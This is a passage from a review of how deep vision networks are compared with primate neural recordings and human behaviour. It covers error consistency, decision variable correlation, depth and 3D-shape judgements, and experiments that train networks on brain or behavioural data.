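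The measure is also noisy. In simulations with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference earlier work had found between people and networks. Klein and colleagues then calculated intervals for a published comparison of 52 networks with people on distorted pictures. People still agreed with each other more than with the networks, but every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. They had to estimate the intervals for Brain-Score's error-consistency scores without the networks' individual answers. One CLIP-trained network came first, and any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

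They suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. Many existing datasets are much smaller, so error consistency can show that networks differ from people but often can't rank similar networks. It would be poor at detecting a small effect of a training objective, but it might still detect a difference as large as the one Xie and colleagues found with i2n.

### Decision variable correlation

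A right or wrong answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, recover that information from internal activity. A decision variable is a number that expresses how strongly an observer favours one of two answers. For a pair of categories such as cars and chairs, they find it as follows:

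1. Take the activity that each picture produces, either in a monkey's recorded neurons or in a network's penultimate layer, and compress it to 25 dimensions.
2. Find the axis through these dimensions that best separates cars from chairs.
3. Project every picture onto the axis. A picture far out on the car side is an easy car, and one near the middle is a hard one.
4. Correlate the two observers' projections across the cars, and separately across the chairs.

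The final score averages these correlations over all pairs of categories. Each correlation covers pictures of a single category, so merely separating cars from chairs does not raise an observer's score.

Suppose a monkey's projections for four cars are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a network's are 8, 6, 4 and 2, with positive numbers meaning "car". Both classify every car correctly, so error consistency is undefined because there are no errors to compare. Decision variable correlation is 1, because the same cars are easy or hard for both. If the network's projections were 2, 4, 6 and 8 instead, it would still classify every car correctly, but the correlation would be −1.

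To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and repeat the analysis on each half:

corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the correlations between half of one observer's data and half of the other's, and r_self is the geometric mean of the two observers' split-half correlations. If the halves of a monkey's data correlate at 0.64 and those of a network's at 0.81, r_self is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. An r_cross of 0.36 then gives a corrected correlation of 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5.

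They applied the method to the macaque recordings used in Brain-Score's V4 and IT benchmarks, with 3,200 pictures in eight categories and 100 neurons from each of two monkeys.

| Compared with monkey V4 and IT | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| 9 networks with adversarial training | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
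| Raw pixels | 0.15 and 0.20 (one value per monkey) |

Networks trained on ImageNet agreed with the monkeys about half as well as the monkeys agreed with each other. The more accurately a network classified ImageNet photographs, the less it agreed with the monkeys (correlation −0.70). The correlation was −0.84 in data from a third monkey, with 168 neurons and a smaller set of networks. Neither adversarial training nor larger datasets improved agreement with the monkeys. Adversarially trained networks agreed closely with each other (0.69), so they seem to have converged on a common solution that differs from the monkeys'. Adversarial training has been found to give better control of IT neurons, but a network can become a better guide to what drives individual neurons without ordering the cars from easy to hard as a monkey's brain does.

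Neural predictivity reflects everything that makes neurons respond, including an object's size and position, while a behavioural score reflects only the final choices. Decision variable correlation falls between the two, because it starts from neural activity but keeps only the part that would help a linear readout choose between two categories. A network could therefore predict most of the variance in IT and still score poorly on this measure, if the variance it missed lay along the axes that separate categories. Applying the measure to Xie's networks would show whether the distance-trained network missed that variance.

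The monkeys viewed the pictures passively, so the measure does not reflect choices they made. The analysis instead assumes that the rest of the brain would use the best linear readout of V4 and IT. The monkeys also agreed more in V4 (0.63) than in IT (0.41), although IT is more closely tied to recognition. Simple image properties may account for part of the agreement, since raw pixels alone score more than half as high as an average network.

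The decline with accuracy also has to be reconciled with Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that i2n kept rising as networks grew. Many of their networks named fewer than 40% of photographs correctly, while the least accurate of Qian and colleagues' 43 networks named 56.5% correctly. The choice of layer may matter too. Qian and colleagues compared the penultimate layer with V4 and IT, but an earlier layer usually matches IT better, and the last layers of the most accurate networks may differ most from V4.

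### Why the readout changes the answer

Error consistency showed barely any agreement between networks and people but close agreement among networks, and later work found that networks trained on larger datasets were more human-like. Decision variable correlation, by contrast, showed modest but clear agreement between networks and monkeys. Networks agreed with one another about as well as the two monkeys did, and larger training sets did not improve agreement with the monkeys.

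Qian and colleagues traced part of the conflict to accuracy. On line drawings, people did well and most networks did badly, which kept κ low. Networks trained on larger datasets do better on unusual pictures, which brings their accuracy closer to a person's and can raise their κ even if their errors are no more humanlike.

The rest came from the readout. Geirhos and colleagues calculated a network's probability for "dog" by averaging its probabilities for all the dog breeds in ImageNet, rather than training a new classifier. On line drawings, this gave networks a strong preference for certain categories. In an extreme case, two networks that called every drawing a bird would both be right on all the birds and wrong on everything else, so κ would be 1 even if they had nothing in common but the bias.

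When Qian and colleagues instead trained a logistic classifier on the penultimate layer, accuracy on the line drawings rose, the preferences weakened and the networks agreed with each other much less. They also calculated κ from the monkey recordings, using trained classifiers for both brains and networks. Average κ was 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys, much the same pattern as with decision variable correlation.

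The better readout depends on the question. Averaging the original probabilities shows how the network behaves with the categories it learned, biases included. A trained classifier, such as the one i2n uses, shows what can be recovered from the network's features, but some of the errors may come from the classifier.

### Fitting a network to human choices

The readout has even more influence when researchers fit it to human answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that such fitting greatly improves networks' predictions on the odd-one-out task. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) asked whether the network that predicts best after fitting is also the most like people.

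Nobody knows which network, if any, represents objects as people do, so they created data for which they did know the answer. First they fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgements. If X holds a network's activity, with one row per image, and W is the fitted transformation, the similarity of every pair of images is

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

The probability of picking image a from a, b and c depends on how similar the other two are:

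p(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

T controls how random the simulated choices are. Avitan and Golan set it so that these choices varied as much as real ones. In the real data, the majority choice of other people predicts a person's choice 67.8% of the time. They then simulated choices from one fitted network, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked whether the network that had produced them was best at predicting new ones. They did this 600 times for each dataset size.

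Guessing would find the right network 5% of the time. The method found it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgements, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic, and the method often chose a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP when another network had produced the judgements. Limiting every network to 500 dimensions, so that each had the same number of weights to fit, did not help.

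Fitting a linear transformation can remove differences between networks. Suppose two networks represent whether an object is natural and how large it is. Network A gives naturalness three times the weight of size, and network B does the reverse. Shown a bear, a mouse and a car, A groups the two animals and picks the car as the odd one out, while B groups the two large things and picks the mouse. Fitting can strengthen naturalness in B and weaken size until B's similarities are identical to A's. Either network can then predict the other's answers perfectly.

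The method succeeded as often as it did because real networks don't contain exactly the same features. But fitting moved the similarity structure of all 20 networks towards that of people. The hardest networks to recover were those that fitting changed most and those whose fitted activity spread over many dimensions. Restricting the transformation made networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people. With the full transformation, several networks predicted the real human judgements almost as well as the noise allows, and none was significantly better than all the others.

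Training objectives were also hard to identify. In a larger set of 30 networks, Avitan and Golan checked whether the winning network had the same kind of training (with labels, without labels, or with images and text) as the network that produced the answers. It did 73.7% of the time, and it was the exact network about 70% of the time. If both figures describe the same simulations, most of the wrong winners had been trained with a different kind of objective.

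This result weakens claims about objectives that rest on fitted similarity scores. It does not apply in the same way to comparisons without fitting, such as the one where Muttenthaler and colleagues found clear differences between loss functions. Nor does it apply directly to i2n, whose classifier is trained on correct object names, not human errors. The simulations also don't support definite conclusions about neural data, and they make the problem easier than it is in practice, because the true model was always among the candidates.

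### Human judgements of distance

Xie and colleagues scored only recognition, so they did not test whether spatially trained networks make human-like errors on spatial tasks. The closest evidence comes from networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. In the first of two studies, *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) asked people to estimate the distance in metres of eight points in each of 654 indoor photographs. They kept the answers of 742 participants and compared them with the estimates of 64 networks.

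People's errors were far from random. Average perceived distance was roughly

2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.81

so a point 2 metres away looked about 2.6 metres away, and one at 8 metres looked about 6.5. People also judged points low in the picture to be nearer than they were.

Since both people and networks track the true distance, their estimates will correlate even if their errors are unrelated. A partial correlation removes this shared part:

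r(1,2 | truth) = (r₁₂ − r₁ₜ r₂ₜ) / √[(1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²)]

Judgements from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.895 with each other and at 0.674 with the truth, which gives a partial correlation of 0.81 after controlling for the truth. Most partial correlations between networks and people were around 0.15 to 0.2, and the highest was about 0.4. Training on physical depth thus produced some human-like errors, but far fewer than people share with each other.

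The second study, *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025), added street scenes, used 16 points per picture and tested 69 networks. This time the researchers adjusted the scale and offset of each picture's estimates before comparing errors. Agreement between people was 0.94 for street scenes and 0.96 for indoor scenes, and networks again scored well below that. The most human-like networks had intermediate accuracy, while the most accurate ones resembled each other more than they resembled people. In the earlier study, more accurate networks had been more human-like in several respects, so the relation between accuracy and human-likeness also depends on the images and the analysis. A network's similarity to people on indoor scenes was only weakly correlated with its similarity on street scenes (0.28).

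Xie's distance network also learned to estimate true distances, not perceived ones. It might match human distance judgements better than a category network does, but there is little reason to expect it to match them as well as another person would.

### Viewpoint and three-dimensional shape

Networks may not need spatial training to make simple depth judgements. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) placed a green camera and a red ball in realistic scenes. They used the same pictures to ask which object was closer and whether the camera could see the ball. They tested 327 models, most of them trained on ordinary image tasks, and for most of these trained a linear readout on the penultimate layer.

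| | People | Networks with a linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 74.7% | 15 within the human range, 3 above it |
| Can the camera see the ball | 86.8% | 53.8% at best, with 50% for guessing |

People found the viewpoint question easier than the depth question, while networks could answer only the depth question. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs better also judged depth order better, with a correlation of 0.66. Recognition training therefore seems to provide useful information about depth, as Hong and colleagues had found for position and size. It is then less certain that a distance-trained network would beat a category-trained one on a spatial test, at least if the test measured accuracy and allowed a trained readout.

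Training whole networks on the viewpoint question brought four of them up to human accuracy. Linsley and colleagues then moved the camera and ball step by step past an obstacle, so that the line of sight between them opened and closed. People were right 87% of the time and the best network 66%. The network had apparently learned to rely on the sizes and positions of the two objects instead of working out the line of sight. Only three people took this test, but the difference is large. It shows that a network can match human accuracy on a spatial task without solving it as people do.

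A model trained on a richer spatial objective has come much closer to human behaviour. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a transformer that learns to estimate depth and camera position from several views of a scene. In their task, an observer sees two views of one object and one view of another, and has to pick out the different object. The objects ranged from chairs to abstract shapes, and more than 300 people took part.

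The researchers trained no readout for the task. VGGT reports a confidence c along with each depth estimate, and in simplified form its loss is

L = c · |error| − α log c

The loss is lowest when c equals α / |error|, so the network learns to output high confidence where its errors are likely to be small. Two views of the same object should therefore give higher confidence than views of different objects. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues ran all three pairs of images through the network and took the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the network's answer.

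On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, the image network that supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28.5. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because DINOv2 processes each image separately and the researchers inferred its answers from the similarity of its features. But VGGT starts from the same features, so the improvement must come from how it processes them after its spatial training.

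VGGT was also less confident on the trials that people more often got wrong. When the researchers sorted trials into 30 groups by the network's confidence, human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident, with a correlation of 0.83. People also took longer on trials that the network solved only in its later layers (a correlation of 0.80). Averaging within groups makes such correlations stronger than they are for single trials, and the correlation with response time fell to 0.16 after controlling for confidence. Bonnen and colleagues accept that this correlation may reflect how hard the trials are rather than a shared way of solving them.

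VGGT, a network trained on depth and camera position, can behave much like people on a task that suits its training. This makes it more plausible that the weak behavioural alignment of Xie's spatially trained networks is partly specific to recognition. But VGGT is far larger than a ResNet-50, sees several views at once and builds on features learned from a huge collection of images. Bonnen and colleagues did not compare it with neural recordings or score its recognition errors, so no single network has yet shown both halves of the double dissociation that Xie's result suggests.

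## Training models directly on neural or behavioural data

If neural and behavioural alignment share a cause, training a network to improve one should also improve the other. Researchers have trained networks to match recorded neurons and, separately, to match people's judgements. The results suggest some link, but few of these experiments measured both kinds of alignment, and many measured robustness to distorted images instead of recognition errors. The experiments also need controls, because almost any extra constraint during training can make a network more robust, even one unrelated to the brain.

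### Training on recordings from IT

The best-known experiment from neurons to behaviour is *Aligning model and macaque inferior temporal cortex representations* (2023) by Dapello, Kar and colleagues. They took a CORnet-S already trained on ImageNet and gave it two goals at once. In outline, the loss is

L = L_class + λ · L_IT

L_class is the usual object classification loss, and L_IT falls as a late layer of the network becomes more similar to IT, as measured by CKA. λ sets the balance between the two losses. CKA is high only when the signals shared with IT dominate the layer, so training to increase it should suppress signals that the neurons lack.

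*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reports that the trained network matched IT better in animals and images left out of the training, resisted adversarial changes better, and agreed more with human behaviour on several benchmarks. The recordings covered only a narrow range of objects, because the monkeys viewed artificially generated pictures of single objects from ten categories, such as bears, elephants and faces.

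This is the most direct evidence for a shared cause, because the experimenters changed neural alignment and behaviour changed too. It also fits Muzellec and Kar's finding that the units IT predicts best also best predict primates' choices. The gain in robustness is weaker evidence, because a network can become harder to fool without becoming more human-like. Qian and colleagues point to studies in which robust networks still made different errors from people.

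### Real, shuffled and synthetic recordings

An extra term in the loss can help a network by stopping it from fitting its training images too closely, an effect known as regularisation. When the term uses neural data, this effect can easily look like a benefit of matching the brain. In an early experiment in 2020, Federer and colleagues trained a small network to name objects while matching one of its early layers to recordings from macaque V1. The network recognised objects more accurately and coped better with wrong labels in its training data, but it improved by a similar amount when they shuffled the recordings among images or replaced them with random numbers that had similar statistics.

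Jain and colleagues tested whether training on recordings from higher visual areas has a different effect. They trained CORnet-Z, an even simpler network than CORnet-S, on small photographs in 100 categories and matched three of its layers to recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT. They measured its accuracy under 19 kinds of distortion that had not appeared in training, such as fog and low contrast. For each version, they trained ten copies, each with the same starting weights as a copy trained without recordings.

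They compared three ways of matching the network to the neurons. InfoNCE is a contrastive loss that pulls the network's and the brain's responses to the same image together and pushes responses to different images apart. VICReg also pulls matching responses together, but it keeps responses varied and features distinct instead of pushing non-matching responses apart. Deep canonical correlation analysis passes both sets of responses through small networks and maximises the correlation between the outputs.

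| Matching loss | Distortions on which recordings significantly helped | Effect of shuffling the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 4 of 19 | significantly different on 9 of 19, and worse on average |
| InfoNCE | 1 of 19 | none |
| Deep canonical correlation | 0 of 19 | much worse on all 19 |

The last row shows why a shuffled control is not enough. Shuffling greatly reduced accuracy there, but correctly matched recordings were no better than no recordings, so the gap between real and shuffled data came from the damage done by wrong targets. Only VICReg did better with matched recordings than with either shuffled recordings or none, for contrast, fog and frost among other distortions. That network was weak, however, naming only about 45% of undistorted photographs correctly, and Jain and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement with people's errors.

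They suggest several reasons why their gains were smaller than those of Dapello and colleagues, who used a deeper network, ImageNet training, a different matching loss and more uniform pictures. With so many differences, it is hard to say how much each mattered.

### Training on human brain scans

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used functional MRI scans of people instead of macaque recordings. A person can view only a few thousand photographs in a scanner, far fewer than a network needs. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to predict one person's brain responses from 8,859 photographs, and used its predictions as targets for other images. The main network, a ResNet-18, had one output for naming objects and another for the predicted brain response:

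L = L_class + α · ‖n(x) − b(x)‖²

For an image x, n(x) is the network's estimate of the brain response, b(x) is the target response, and α is the weight of the brain term. Seven networks each learned to match responses from a different visual area while sorting ImageNet photographs into 50 categories.

All seven networks resisted adversarial changes better than the controls, and those trained on later brain areas generally did better than those trained on V1 or V2. The controls included a network with no brain term, one whose targets came from an untrained predictor, and two whose targets belonged to the wrong images. If the benefit came only from general regularisation, at least some of these controls should have shown it. The brain areas ranked in the same order with other kinds of attack, with another set of photographs, and when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions.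 The order was similar with data from three other people.

The trained networks also behaved more like people when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, relying on shape more often than ordinary networks did. Networks made smoother by a standard penalty on large weights relied on shape less than the trained networks, and especially less than those trained on later areas. However, a preference for shape is only a broad similarity to people, and does not show that a network fails on the same individual images.

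The ranking of the brain areas is hard to interpret because TO, the motion-sensitive region that gave the best results, also had cleaner scans and a more accurate predictor. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data quality might explain its lead. The controls also lack an informative comparison with a target that matches each image and comes from a trained network but has no connection to the brain.

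Adversarial training offers such a comparison because it makes networks robust without brain data. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained networks predict V1 neurons better than ordinary ones. But Qian and colleagues found that these networks are no closer to macaque V4 and IT when measured by decision variable correlation. Greater robustness can therefore make a network more like early visual areas without bringing it closer to the signals that separate categories in higher areas.

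### Fine-tuning on eight sets of recordings

The widest test of transfer comes from Gokce and colleagues, whose study of scale also included training on neural data. They first fitted a linear map from a pretrained network to the recordings. They then froze the map and adjusted the network to reduce the map's prediction errors, while continuing to train it on ImageNet:

L = 0.1 · L_class + L_neural

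They then fitted new maps and scored the network on all eight neural datasets. Six of these were also large enough for training, and the researchers trained a separate network on each.

Training on neural data raised a small vision transformer's average neural score from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gain is small but extends beyond the training data. On average, the score rose by 0.0112 on the dataset used for training, by 0.0058 on other datasets from the same type of recording, and by 0.0049 on different types, so nearly half the improvement carried over between types such as brain scans and EEG. Because the datasets come from different individuals, and some from different species, the network must have learned something more general than one subject's responses.

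Shuffling the recordings among images lowered neural scores, even on datasets not used in training, so the gains depended on the correct pairing of image and response. Training on later visual areas helped more than training on early ones. More recordings generally helped, with no sign of a plateau. The exception was one noisy EEG dataset, where training slightly lowered scores.

With five times as many passes through the data and a learning rate 50 times higher, the score fell by about 0.16 even on the training dataset. The gains also depended on architecture. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt improved little and sometimes got worse, so the same procedure probably wouldn't do much for the ResNets in Xie's experiment.

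Gokce and colleagues measured neural scores and ImageNet accuracy but not recognition errors, so their results do not show whether behavioural alignment improved. An average neural gain of 0.006 would also be a weak test of a shared cause, especially as accuracy fell. Scoring the fine-tuned networks on i2n would be a better test. If i2n rose most in the networks with the largest neural gains, despite the loss of accuracy, that would support a link between neural and behavioural alignment.

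### From the regions people use to IT

The neural harmonizer works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to neurons. It trains a network to rely on the parts of a photograph that people rely on, as recorded in the ClickMe game. The network's own map comes from its gradients, which show how strongly a small change at each point in the image would affect its answer. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

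L = L_class + λ · Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − hᵢ‖

where gᵢ is the network's map and hᵢ the human one, both blurred to level i and put on a common scale. Comparing them at several levels of blur rewards a network for finding the right region even if it misses the exact pixels.

Linsley and colleagues trained six networks in this way, from the older convolutional VGG16 to a recent transformer. About 200,000 ImageNet photographs had human maps, and for the rest the networks learned only to name the objects. They then compared how well these six and 135 other networks predicted the recordings from face-responsive parts of IT in two monkeys. In all three sets of recordings, the harmonized networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of the 135.

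Information about human behaviour improved predictions of monkey neurons, even though the training used no neural data and the animals, neurons and test photographs were all new to the model. An analysis of two ResNet-50 networks suggests an explanation. The ordinary network based its predictions largely on backgrounds, edges and mixtures of body parts, whereas the harmonized one relied mainly on faces, heads and arms. IT neurons respond to such features, so a network that learns to ignore the background should predict them better.

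It is less clear whether the details of the human maps matter. Most of the 135 comparison networks had been trained by other groups with different procedures, so they differed from the harmonized networks in more than the maps. A stricter experiment would train the same six designs once with maps shuffled among photographs and once with simple outlines of the object. If outlines worked as well, the benefit would come from ignoring backgrounds rather than from anything specific to human vision. Even the harmonized networks explained only 50% to 60% of the variance in neural activity.

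The harmonizer shows that one kind of behavioural information can improve IT prediction. Making a network's recognition errors more human-like may not have the same effect, because two observers can use the same part of an image and still give different answers.

### Training on similarity judgements

Human judgements of similarity offer another way to train a network on behaviour. The simplest method keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the weighting of its features, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did in 2022 when they fitted a linear transformation to odd-one-out choices. This greatly improved agreement with people, but it should have little effect on neural predictivity. Suppose X is a layer's activity and the transformation multiplies it by a matrix A that can be reversed. If weights w predicted a neuron before, the weights A⁻¹w make exactly the same prediction afterwards:

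(XA)(A⁻¹w) = Xw

The transformation would not change the neural score under ordinary regression with enough images. In practice, laboratories use regressions that favour strong signals, so the score could shift somewhat, while RSA or CKA scores could change a lot. Such a dissociation reflects the measures more than the network, because the transformation adds no new information.

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler and colleagues found that simply fitting a network to human similarity judgements disturbed the finer structure of its representation and made it less useful for other tasks. Preserving that structure while changing the broad arrangement of objects helped networks learn new categories from a few examples. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), they trained a teacher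 network on human judgements and used it to fine-tune other large networks. The fine-tuned networks matched people better on several similarity tasks, including a new set of judgements, and generalised better to unusual images, but these results do not measure neural alignment.

There is some evidence of a neural benefit. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that image models aligned with human judgements make it easier to work out from brain activity what a person is seeing. Decoding predicts a model's features from the brain, so it is closer to reverse predictivity than to the usual neural score. Better decoding could mean that the models have gained features the brain shares, that they have lost features it lacks, or that broad categories, which brain recordings convey relatively well, now account for more of their activity. Training the same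 models on shuffled judgements would help test whether any simplification of their features improves decoding.

### Why a good fit does not reveal the objective

Training a network on recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT) would not show what made IT the way it is, even if the network matched IT perfectly. The network learns from IT's responses, not from what produced them, so the result could be the same whether evolution and experience shaped IT for naming objects, judging distance or both. Training on behaviour has the same limitation.

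Features that accompany brain-like representations can also be mistaken for their cause. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) investigated why networks trained on brain scans were more robust. The more robust networks relied more on a middle band of image detail, neither very coarse nor very fine, that people need to recognise objects (rank correlation 0.98). The researchers then trained new networks to rely on the same band without brain data. Robustness fell, and the networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary ones. Training networks to rely on coarse detail made them only slightly more robust, although it changed their reliance on different kinds of detail far more than training on brain scans had.

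The same caution applies to training objectives, since task performance and neural alignment also rose together in Xie's distance network. Changing one and measuring the other is a better test. A natural objective has to pass that test without using the recordings it is meant to explain.

Neuroscientists disagree about how to use their data to build models. In *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design*, Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues (2024) contrast fitting models directly to recordings with building general findings about the brain into them. As an example of the second approach, they cite networks whose first stage imitates known properties of V1. These networks were more robust and better predicted activity in higher visual areas. This result is easier to interpret than a direct fit because the experimenters know which property they added. In a small poll at a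 2022 conference, audience members were more likely than speakers to think it was too early to collect data specifically for building models.

Direct fitting could still help explain the dissociation in Xie's experiment if it were done without a loss for naming objects. All the neural training described above included such a loss, so it could not show whether IT recordings can replace that objective. One could train the distance-trained network to match IT recordings, without giving it any object names, and measure i2n before and after. A large rise in i2n that did not occur with shuffled recordings would mean that IT activity contains the information for human-like recognition that distance training failed to provide. If i2n stayed low while the match to new IT recordings improved, the dissociation would persist even in a network trained directly on IT data.
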